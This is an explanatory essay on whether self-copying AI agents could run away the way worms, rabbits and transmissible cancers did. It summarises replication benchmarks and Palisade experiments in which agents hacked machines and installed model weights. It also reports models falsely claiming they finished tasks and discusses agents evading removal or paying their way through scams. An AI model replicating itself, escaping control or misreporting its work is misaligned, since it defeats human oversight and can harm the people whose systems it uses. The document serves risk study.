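# How AI agents differ from viruses, invasive species and computer worms as runaway replicators: compute, points of control and planning

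## How replicators run away, and what the precedents have in common

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through other software, such as by running commands, writing code, sending messages or renting a server. A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, such as a gene, a tumour cell, a computer worm or an AI agent that can install itself on a second machine. Replicators sometimes multiply faster than anyone removes them. Viruses, invasive species and computer worms have all done this without anyone directing them, and several writers treat them as precedents for populations of AI agents. AI agents differ from these older replicators because they need expensive computing power concentrated in relatively few places, they often run on paid accounts that a company can close, the companies that host them can watch them,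 and they can plan.

### Substrate and reproduction number

A replicator needs a substrate, which is whatever it must occupy to run and copy itself. A virus needs host cells, a rabbit needs habitat, a worm needs vulnerable computers, and an AI agent needs processors that can run a language model. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before something removes it. A population that starts with N copies has about N × R^g copies after g generations, as long as free substrate remains.

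At R = 1.5, 100 copies become 150 in the next generation, about 5,800 after ten generations and more than 330,000 after twenty. If R is 0.9 instead, the same 100 copies fall to 90, then to 35 after ten generations and 12 after twenty. The outbreak ends after producing about 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 copies in all, including the first 100. Starting with more copies raises that total, but it stays finite. When R is above 1, the total grows without limit unless something lowers R. A defender can therefore end an outbreak without finding every copy. Preventing 40% of new copies is enough to lower R from 1.5 to 0.9.

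R is an average, so a small population can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If the number of offspring per copy varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (a Poisson distribution, in the standard model), the line descended from a single copy dies out about 42% of the time. The chance that ten independent lines all die out is less than 1 in 6,000.

Growth at R = 1.5 cannot last, because the copies use up their substrate. A replicator that picks places at random makes more and more of its attempts on places already taken, so R is proportional to the share still free. An initial R of 1.5 falls to 1 once a third of the substrate is full, provided that removed copies free their places. The population therefore follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and levels off.

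R also doesn't measure speed. A generation can last seconds or years, and people's ability to respond in time depends on the length of a generation as much as on R.

### A worm: Slammer, 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without help from users. Slammer, which began to spread on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software, was the fastest worm seen until then. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs how it spread. Slammer was 376 bytes long, small enough to fit into a single network packet with its addressing headers. Code Red, a worm from 2001, was about 4 kilobytes.

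Each copy sent itself to random Internet addresses as fast as its host's connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early on. Of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, or about one in 57,000, so a copy would find a new host about every 14 seconds. This roughly fits the growth reported in the same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). In the first minute, the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red.

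Going from one machine to 75,000 takes a little over sixteen doublings, which at that pace is less than two and a half minutes. But Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines, because its copies competed for bandwidth and there were fewer and fewer uninfected machines left to find. After about three minutes the copies were sending more than 55 million packets a second in total, and large parts of the network had no bandwidth left for more.

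Neither brake came from people defending their networks. Many sites began filtering the worm's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, but the owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and knocked out cash machines.

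### An invasive species: rabbits in Australia

Rabbits took half a century to fill their habitat in Australia, and many earlier introductions failed. Five domestic rabbits reached Sydney with the first British fleet in 1788, and at least 90 more importations followed over the next 70 years, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. Most of the resulting populations died out or did not spread. On Christmas Day 1859, a ship landed 24 rabbits at Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted to hunt them. Within three years he had thousands. The front then advanced at about 100 kilometres a year, and in 50 years rabbits covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal.

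In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of 187 rabbits, 62 of them from the Australian mainland, to find out why this introduction succeeded where others had failed. A change in the land should have caused several local populations to expand at once, whereas an invasion by a new kind of rabbit should have left rabbits across the country descended from one introduction. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 belonged to a single genetic group spread over thousands of kilometres. The other five came from Sydney and a nearby national park. Austin's shipment included wild-caught rabbits, and Alves and colleagues argue that their wild ancestry made them better suited to the bush than the tame rabbits brought earlier.

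Farmers had also opened large pastures and were killing predators, and the same authors accept that both helped. It seems that the substrate was largely ready, and that a modest difference in the replicator was enough to raise R above 1.

### Ordinary and transmissible cancers

A tumour is a population of replicators whose entire substrate is one body. Its cells divide faster than they die, so R, counted cell by cell, is above 1. The tumour dies with the patient because its cells have no way of reaching another person, and a second person's immune system would normally destroy them as foreign tissue. *The devil is in the details* (Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues, 2018) lists the known exceptions as a few organ recipients with suppressed immune systems and a small number of transmissions from mother to fetus. The R of an ordinary cancer, counted body by body, is therefore practically zero.

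The facial tumour of Tasmanian devils escapes this limit. Devils, carnivorous marsupials that live wild only in Tasmania, bite one another when they mate or compete for food, and a bite can plant living tumour cells in the next animal. The 2006 paper *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* described the early evidence. Every tumour that biologists had examined carried the same complex rearrangement of chromosomes, which points to one cell line passing from animal to animal. *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* (Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison, 2024) reports that the line began in a single devil in the 1980s and has since spread through almost the entire population. It is less clear how the tumour gets past the immune system. One proposal is that its cells suppress the surface molecules that mark tissue as foreign, but a second transmissible devil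 tumour still makes a component of those molecules.

The review *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* estimates that there were 130,000 to 150,000 Tasmanian devils, the hosts of a transmissible cancer, in the early 1990s. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) report in *The devil in more detail* that numbers have since fallen by an average of 77% across nine infected sites.

They also report that the tumour's R rose to about 3.5 and has since dropped to about 1. These estimates are disputed. Stammnitz and colleagues showed that the genetic study behind them had sequenced the tumours' DNA at too little depth, and that its mutation rate was more than a thousand times their own estimate. Storfer and colleagues concede that the rate was too high, but say that a reanalysis of both groups' data still shows R declining. Reanalysing the same samples does not answer Stammnitz and colleagues'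 second objection, which is that both groups chose samples for diversity rather than at random, so neither set can yield a reliable R. It is safer to say only that the tumour spread very widely, that devils have become scarce and that both survive.

### Four shared conditions

In all three cases copying was easy, chiefly because something else supplied the resources. Slammer used its hosts' processors and network connections, the rabbits ate pasture that farmers had made, and a tumour lives on its host's blood supply. A copy of an AI agent needs far more resources, whether it carries its own model or calls one that a company hosts.

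The substrate was also plentiful and poorly guarded: unpatched servers, pasture with few predators, devils whose immune systems let the foreign cells grow. How much counts as plentiful depends on the replicator. Attackers had regarded groups of fewer than 20,000 vulnerable machines as too sparse for a worm that searches at random, but Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect such a group in under an hour. Cane toads, introduced to Queensland in 1935 to control sugar cane pests, spread more slowly where the substrate was poorer. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) reports that their front accelerated from under 15 to over 50 kilometres a year across the open tropical north-west, while a second front from the same introduction never exceeded 10 on the cooler route south.

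Nobody oversaw the entire spread in any of these cases. Network operators saw only their own traffic, and researchers later reconstructed the Slammer worm's path from traffic logged at blocks of unused addresses. Settlers in Australia bred rabbits and moved them around the country for decades. Biologists first recognised the Tasmanian devil's facial tumour in 1996, some years after it had begun to spread.

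Finally, variation was blind, meaning that changes in the copies arose whether or not they would help the copies spread. The toads are the best-measured example. Shine and colleagues pooled 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 animals and found that toads crossing tropical Australia had gone from moving about 20 metres a day to about 200. The toads sped up without aiming to reach the west coast, because in each generation only the fastest movers reached the front, where they bred with one another. Biologists call this process spatial sorting. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (2016) points out that it can increase speed even when moving faster does not benefit the individual toad.

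Slammer fits awkwardly here because a person wrote it and presumably meant it to spread, and its copies did not vary. But like the toads, it had no foresight after release. Its author made two mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so each copy cycled through only a fraction of the Internet. Every descendant repeated the mistakes because the worm could not detect or correct them.

The precedents were also all blind, meaning that none of them could plan. Easy copying, an open substrate and a lack of oversight all raise R, but blindness did not help any of these replicators. Blind variation is slow and wasteful, and they ran away in spite of it.

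### The argument from precedent

Writers have extended these cases to AI since at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* described a scenario in which general-purpose algorithms gradually gain autonomy and end up out of control without anyone's malicious intent. Rainey (2023) reasons directly from viruses and other invasive organisms to self-replicating AIs that could spread uncontrollably and deplete resources. The forum essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* includes Australia's rabbits among its analogies for the risks of superintelligence. The fullest treatment, *Evolvable AI* (2026) by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two biologists and an AI researcher), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

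Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Simple replicators, with no foresight, ran away where copying was cheap, substrate was plentiful and poorly guarded, and nobody oversaw the whole.
2. AI agents that can copy themselves will meet the same conditions, or more favourable ones.
3. Under given conditions, a replicator that can plan spreads at least as readily as one that cannot.
4. Therefore an unplanned runaway of AI agents is a live risk.

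The third premise usually goes unstated. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute where one of the three researchers works, comes close to stating it by saying that evolvable AI could improve itself by design and would not have to wait for useful mutations.

Three of the four differences count against the second premise. If computing power is expensive and concentrated, copying is not cheap and substrate is not plentiful. If agents depend on accounts, hosts and payment services that a few companies can cut off, the substrate is not poorly guarded. If those companies can see what runs on their machines, somebody oversees a good part of the whole. Planning bears on the third premise instead, and could strengthen or weaken it. An agent that foresees its removal may take steps to avoid it, and would then spread more readily than an invasive toad. But unlike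 a virus, an agent may also decline to copy itself if it foresees the harm or expects its developers to object.

The first premise is historically true, but it rests on cases chosen because they ran away. About ninety rabbit importations did not lead to a runaway population. Transmissible cancers are rarer still, since Storfer and colleagues counted only four known examples in 2018, compared with all the tumours that have died with their hosts. These cases show that replicators can run away without a planner, but they can't be used to estimate the odds that a new one will. They therefore support calling a runaway a "live risk", but not "likely".

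In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry challenges the second premise on different grounds. He argues that people have always controlled the reproduction of AI systems, so their development is closer to dog breeding than to an invasion. He still thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-reproducing systems, by accident or on purpose. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous but disagree about how near it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. That is a reasonable ground for taking precautions, but it does not settle whether the second premise is true. Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) is more useful on that question, because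 they ask for measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

### Growth, persistence and dominance

"Runaway" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. Runaway growth means that R stays above 1 for many generations. Persistence means only that the population does not disappear, which can happen with R near 1. Dominance is much stronger and means that the population holds so much compute, money or infrastructure that people cannot remove it without unacceptable losses.

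Slammer did little besides spread, though Moore and colleagues warned that a subtler worm could have stopped sending after ten minutes and lain dormant on machines that might never have been identified. Rabbits in Australia have persisted despite disease. A virus that escaped from a test site on an Australian island in 1995 at first cut their numbers by more than 90%, but later monitoring found average reductions of 67% in drier areas and 28% in wetter ones, according to *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* (2022). About 200 million wild rabbits live in Australia today. For the devil tumour, one model that Storfer and colleagues cite projected the epidemic a century ahead. The tumour died out in 57% of simulations, the devils died out in 21%, and the two coexisted in 22%.

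None of these populations became dominant in the sense defined here. Rabbits are very hard to get rid of because they are scattered and breed fast, but they control nothing that Australians need in order to act against them. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the claim in *Evolvable AI* that an efficient self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That is a claim about dominance, and the examples of rabbits and worms do not support it.

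Boudry expects that feral AIs would at most persist. He grants that they would be hard to stamp out, because every imperfect attempt at removal favours the copies that evade it. But he points out that virus writers and antivirus firms have fought for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. In a footnote he allows one exception, that humans wiped out several species of large animals at the end of the last ice age. He attributes this to the gap in intelligence and technology between hunters and prey, and adds that feral AIs would face tame AIs working for people. The exception still counts against his view, because the species that won was the one that could plan.

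## What an AI agent must copy in order to multiply

The Slammer worm could copy itself in a single network packet. A running AI agent has four parts, and the largest can be hundreds of millions of times the size of Slammer. But an agent doesn't always have to copy that part, because a company may already be running it. How easily agents could multiply therefore depends on which parts they have to copy.

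### The parts of a running agent

The largest part of an AI agent is its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output. To run, the weights need inference software, which loads them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and computes a response to each request. A harness, which is an ordinary program, carries out the model's decisions, for instance by running a command the model has written, and feeds the result back to the model. The last part is a handful of text files. Some contain instructions about the agent's purpose and character, and others hold the notes, to-do lists and history that serve as its memory.

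Two agents that use the same model and harness differ only in the text files that define them. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) puts the files that define one OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. The rest of OpenClaw has about 8,000 files, but an agent doesn't need to copy them because anyone can download them from a public repository.

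### Weight-carrying and file-only copies

A copy that carries its own model weights runs the model on the new machine, which needs enough disk space to store the weights and GPUs with enough memory to hold them. Once the copy is running, no model provider can refuse its requests or close its account. The experimental worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also needs no commercial AI platform, because it runs on stolen processors.

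A file-only copy consists of the agent's instructions, memory and harness. It calls a model that somebody else hosts, so it can run on a cheap server without a GPU. But it depends on the company that rents out the server, an account with a model provider and money to pay them both, unless it can find free services or use somebody else's credentials.

An agent can move from one kind of copying to the other. A file-only agent can switch to a different provider, and if it gets hold of a suitable GPU, it can download an open model, meaning one whose weights anyone may copy and run. A copy that carries its own weights doesn't have to get them from its parent either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Palisade Research, a security research lab, in which agents installed models on other machines. Most of the successful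 agents sent the weights directly, but some chose to download them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models.

The weights in the main Palisade test belonged to Qwen3.5-122B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, and came to about 119 gigabytes.

| Contents of a copy | Size | Multiple of Slammer | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, complete | 376 bytes | 1 | 3 microseconds |
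| Defining files of an OpenClaw agent | about 50 kilobytes | about 130 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Weights of Qwen3.5-122B | about 119 gigabytes | about 316 million | 16 minutes |

Uploading the weights over a slow, 10-megabit-a-second home connection would take 26 hours, while the OpenClaw files would take 0.04 seconds. Data centres have much faster connections, so the delay is tolerable for a copy that spreads between them. The size of the weights matters more because it limits where a copy can run. Slammer could run on ordinary database servers, whereas Qwen3.5-122B occupied two H100s, data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few servers that an intruder could reach over the Internet have comparable hardware.

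### Whether file-only agents would spread first

Eggsyntax argues that agents that copy only their files will spread sooner than agents that copy their weights, but will do less harm. Copying the files requires little. In a harmless case, a user tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent rents a virtual server with her credentials, downloads the OpenClaw software, adds its own files and starts the copy. Models available in early 2026 could do all of this. The copy becomes dangerous when nobody supervises it or when it pays its bills by running scams.

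Agents that copy only their text files may appear sooner than agents that copy their own weights, partly because moving a few text files takes far less skill than getting a large weights file out of a company that guards it. Selection could also begin early, because an agent changes its own files whenever it adds to its notes, and the versions that spread best would become more common. File-only agents may also do less harm, because they could spread with much less ability than a model would need to steal its own weights and run them elsewhere. A model that could do that would be so capable that a takeover would be a real risk. Eggsyntax expects file-only agents to cause fraud, phishing, spam and wasted computing power, and considers computer viruses the closest comparison.

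In a reply to readers, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams started by people. One reason was that open models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies hosting the best models could intervene. A reader who ran an OpenClaw agent added that a useful agent needed an expensive model, and that theirs mostly waited for permission to act.

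The argument for "sooner" is convincing about copying, but the argument for "less harm" works only for closed models, whose weights a company keeps to itself. An agent that runs on an open model does not need to steal weights. The smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments has 27 billion parameters and runs on one GPU. It is far less capable than the best models, so agents may be able to copy their weights well before they could attempt a takeover. A model provider still could not switch them off, as it could a file-only agent.

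An agent that copies only its files may also fail to preserve its character if the new copy uses a different model, because the same instructions can produce a different character there. *Persona self replication experiment* (April 2026) tested whether a character could overcome this. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit, a type that claims its own identity. Users had spread such personas in 2025 by sharing prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 224 conversations until it favoured the persona. The persona then specified what a successor should preserve, with help from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. From these specifications, the two models generated 50 new conversations, which the researchers used to train a fresh GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

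The GPT-4o successor adopted the persona readily. Each model rated seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, and the researchers calculated a score by subtracting the average of the other six ratings from the persona's rating. The score rose from −1.08 in ordinary GPT-4o to +1.38 in its successor, but only from +0.25 to +0.42 with Llama. The researchers then showed the original persona pairs of answers to 50 questions, one its own and one from a successor that had the persona's written prompt, and asked it to pick its own. It chose correctly 58% of the time against the GPT-4o successor and 52% against the Llama successor, where guessing would give 50%.

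But the written prompt seems to have mattered more than the training. Without the prompt, the original could tell the trained GPT-4o successor from itself in 49 of 50 cases. When an untrained GPT-4o had the prompt, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 39 of 50 cases. The test is weak because the persona was its own judge and the researchers reworded its instructions after it had favoured exaggerated imitations. Still, the results suggest that a text file accounted for most of the resemblance for this persona, which makes it easier to spread by copying only files. The experiment measured how faithful a copy can be. It doesn't show how fast copies would multiply, because the successors didn't have to find or pay for a server.

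### The component abilities

A copy needs more than files to survive on its own. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, divides autonomous replication into four abilities and tests them with 20 families of tasks. The institute's summary describes the four abilities as follows:

- Obtaining weights means getting a model's weights out of a controlled environment, with security measures of varying strength in the way.
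- Obtaining resources means acquiring money or compute. One task is to open a cloud account, and another is to pass a simulated identity check.
- Replicating onto compute means installing a working copy on new machines. The hardest version asks whether that copy can do the same again.
- Persistence means keeping access to those machines for long periods without coming back under human control.

A file-only agent can do without the weights but needs the other three abilities.

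The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest form of 9 of them. A task counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time scores above 50%. A real replicator would need all the steps to work in sequence, and four independent steps that each work half the time would all work only about 6% of the time.

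The models of 2025 were good at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check every time and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others stopped when they noticed that the environment was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do. According to the Institute, a model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that passes them all might still be unable to.

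The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks progress on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running. In its tests of models released up to October 2025, the Institute saw no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would spontaneously try to replicate.

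### Copying with access already given

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested only the installation step. In their first study, from December 2024, Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on that study, describes the copies as running on a separate filesystem and finds gaps in the statistics. According to *Resource acquisition*, a secondary account, 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves in a follow-up study, including some with only 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate for Qwen2.5-32B from the Fudan group's 2025 work.

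In the 2025 work, the agents already had access to the place where the copy would run. A replicator in the wild would have to pay for that access or break in.

### The Palisade experiment

Air and colleagues also required the agent to break into the machine that would host the copy. Each run began with an agent on one simulated machine and a single prompt telling it to break into a named second machine, obtain login details and install a working model there. The researchers had given each target one fairly easy weakness and no defensive software, and had stored login details inside the web application, where real applications rarely keep them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

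The Qwen agents copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents have no access to theirs, which stay with Anthropic and OpenAI, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. A successful run by Claude Opus 4.6 therefore produced a copy of Qwen. Many agents refused the task. Air and colleagues left those runs out of their main success rates, but the last column below includes them.

| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
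|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 (62%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 (19%) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 (10%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 (6%) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 (56%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

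The last column is better for estimating R, because an agent that refuses makes no copies. But refusals offer limited protection, because they varied with the wording of the prompt and anyone who has an open model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

Breaking in was seldom the hardest part. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.5, released between the two Claude models in the table, also broke in every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of its copies responded. Most of the improvement up to Opus 4.6 therefore came in moving and starting a large model, which the creators of earlier worms never had to do. Air and colleagues attribute most late-stage failures to transfers that timed out and to agents that filled their context window, the amount of text a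 model can consider at once.

The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. They saved a machine that an agent had set up, started a new run from it against a different target, then repeated the process. Excluding refusals, success for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second (10 of 114 runs) and 6% in the third (6 of 94). The drop from 9% to 6% could be chance. No agent refused in the second generation, but 78% did in the third.

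The success rate fell in later generations because more runs failed during installation, after the agent had taken full control of the target. Agents gained full control in 64% of first-generation runs and in 94% and 96% of the later ones, so the different weaknesses of the later targets do not explain the drop. One possible reason for the installation failures is that each agent had arranged its machine in its own way, so the next agent started from an unfamiliar and perhaps untidy setup.

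At a success rate of 6%, a copy would have to make about 17 attempts before somebody removed it to bring R up to 1. At 19%, five or six attempts would be enough. If the third generation's refusals count as failures, the number of attempts needed rises to about 70. These figures assume a supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory.

In a separate demonstration, the team rented four machines from three cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. No human helped, but each machine already had the next target's address. The three new copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, whereas a copy of the Slammer worm needed about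 14 seconds to find a new host. Air and colleagues report one successful chain and give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is reliable.

Outside experts mostly accepted the result but questioned how far it applies. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, said that the agent had performed "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" and that the most powerful models need too many resources to copy themselves this way. Another expert, O'Reilly, pointed out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself for decades, but said he knew of no real-world case in which it also copied a language model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable machines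 with suitable GPUs.

### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from these experiments. The Decoder's article *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in one simulated scenario, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Starting from one agent, that takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or a doubling about every 53 minutes, which is close to the pace of the chain across four machines.

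Palisade presents the number as an upper limit. The simulator combines the team's replication times and success rates with an unlimited supply of targets, so growth never slows for lack of resources, as Slammer's did. Every simulated target is also as easy to find and break into as those in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to search for machines, and most of those it found would have better defences or no suitable GPU.

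The figure of 13,000 copies is also less credible if the simulator gives every descendant Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%. In the experiment, Opus made copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded at most 19% of the time. A real lineage that began with Opus would therefore slow down after the first generation, unless Opus's own weights had leaked. If all 13,000 copies did run Qwen3.5-122B on the hardware from the experiment, they would occupy 26,000 H100s.

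## Rented compute: whether a copy can pay for itself

The 13,000 copies in Palisade's simulation ran on machines they had broken into, so they paid no rent. Two H100s, enough to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B, rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. At that price, renting hardware for 13,000 such copies would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour.

### What makes compute scarce

Compute is processor time, which for a language model mostly means time on GPUs. It is scarce in that its owner meters each customer's use, charges for it and cannot sell the same time twice. One GPU can answer several customers' requests at once, but those requests share its fixed capacity.

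A rabbit also needs food to stay alive, and more of it to raise young, but it can eat grass without a seller's agreement. Australia's rabbits ate pasture that farmers wanted for sheep, without having to buy it. An agent that rents its compute needs one party to pay it and another to accept its money, and it has to bid for GPUs against everyone else who wants them.

An agent that can't pay for rented compute stops running, but this is less final than an animal starving. The agent's files may survive in free or cheap storage, and a person or a scheduled program can then start it again.

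*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes simulated worlds in which agents need energy to keep operating. Without any economic instructions, the agents produced things of value, traded resources, temporarily supported one another and negotiated over access to opportunities. So needing energy to survive may be enough to start agents trading. A simulation can't show whether human customers would pay them enough to cover a cloud bill.

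### The budget rule

Suppose a copy earns y dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. It survives as long as y is at least c, or until its savings run out. Suppose also that starting another copy costs K dollars, and that providers or other defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each hour. If the copies spend their whole surplus on making more copies, then:

growth rate per hour = (y − c) / K − d

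An average copy lasts 1/d hours, so the reproduction number is R = (y − c) / (K × d). R is above 1 only if the average copy saves more than K before something removes it.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states two separate conditions for an agent to support itself. Its expected revenue must cover the costs of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, and the agent and its copies must start new ones faster than others take them down. The budget rule links these conditions because new copies are paid for from surplus revenue. A population that only breaks even starts no copies, so any steady rate of removal eventually wipes it out.

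For example, suppose a copy pays $1.50 an hour for a GPU, earns $2.50 and gives each new copy a week's rent, about $250, as a reserve. Each copy then needs a little over ten days to save enough for another. If no copies are removed, the population doubles about once a week. If copies last 30 days on average, R is about 2.9 and the population doubles every eleven days. If they last only a week on average, R is about 0.7 and the population dies out. Even in the fastest case, the population grows tens of thousands of times more slowly than Slammer did, so people have far more time to respond.

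Some of the surplus may go to the developer instead of into copies. Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents will probably share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a kind of tax, because developers will want a return. A developer who takes half the surplus halves R. But income can also include gifts. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that people may help such agents because the agents persuade or pay them, or because they like the idea of free-living AI. An agent with a sponsor can run at a loss for as long as the sponsor is willing to cover it.

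### What a copy has to earn

The smaller Qwen models that Palisade used ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. If a copy carries its own weights and keeps its GPU all year, the rent costs about $8,800 to $17,500, whether or not the copy has any work.

A file-only copy pays for each token, a unit of text of roughly three-quarters of a word. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. An agent sends the model its instructions and recent history with every call, and pays for them each time. A call with 20,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 18 cents, so an agent that makes one call a minute spends $10.80 an hour. This leaves out the rent for a small server and any discount for repeated input.

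| Type of copy | Cost per hour | Cost per year, running constantly | Earnings needed per paid hour, if a quarter of hours are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights, one A100 | $1–2 | $8,760–17,520 | $4–8 |
| Own weights, two H100s | $5–8 | $43,800–70,080 | $20–32 |
| File-only, Fable 5.2, one call a minute | $10.80 | about $94,600 | about $11 |

The last figure in the file-only row is low because a copy with nothing to do can cut its calls to one an hour, which costs 18 cents. File-only copies are therefore expensive to run at full speed but cost little while they wait. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes the same trade-off in always-on agents, which wake at intervals to look for work and pay for a model call each time. Cheaper models reduce the bill a good deal. Qu and colleagues cite about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5 in some configurations.

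None of these costs is high by human standards. Renting an A100 for an hour costs less than a third of the US federal hourly minimum wage of $7.25. Whether a copy can pay for itself depends mostly on whether it can find and keep paying customers.

### Whether agents can do work that people pay for

The best measure of the work itself is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and range from logos and sound effects to floor plans. Half the projects cost the client $200 or less, but a few expensive ones raise the average to about $633. Human experts compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

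In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% and the next model on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5, only 21.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

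These rates allow a rough test of the budget rule. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 15.8%, an average project would bring in about $100 per attempt, which is less than the cap. At 41.3%, it would bring in about $261. If Fable 5.2 also spends $150 per attempt, agents passed break-even on the average project between July and November 2026. They would still lose money on a $200 project, which would bring in about $83 per attempt. An agent could concentrate on higher-priced projects, since the Center found in July that success rates were no lower on projects that take people longer.

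But the benchmark leaves out most of what makes freelancing hard. The researchers gave each agent a brief and the necessary files, and excluded any project that involved dealing with a client. A copy would have to win the job with no track record, agree the terms and collect the money. It would also disappoint more than half its clients, and it might not know which ones. The Center reports that agents are too optimistic about their own work, and that its automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude.

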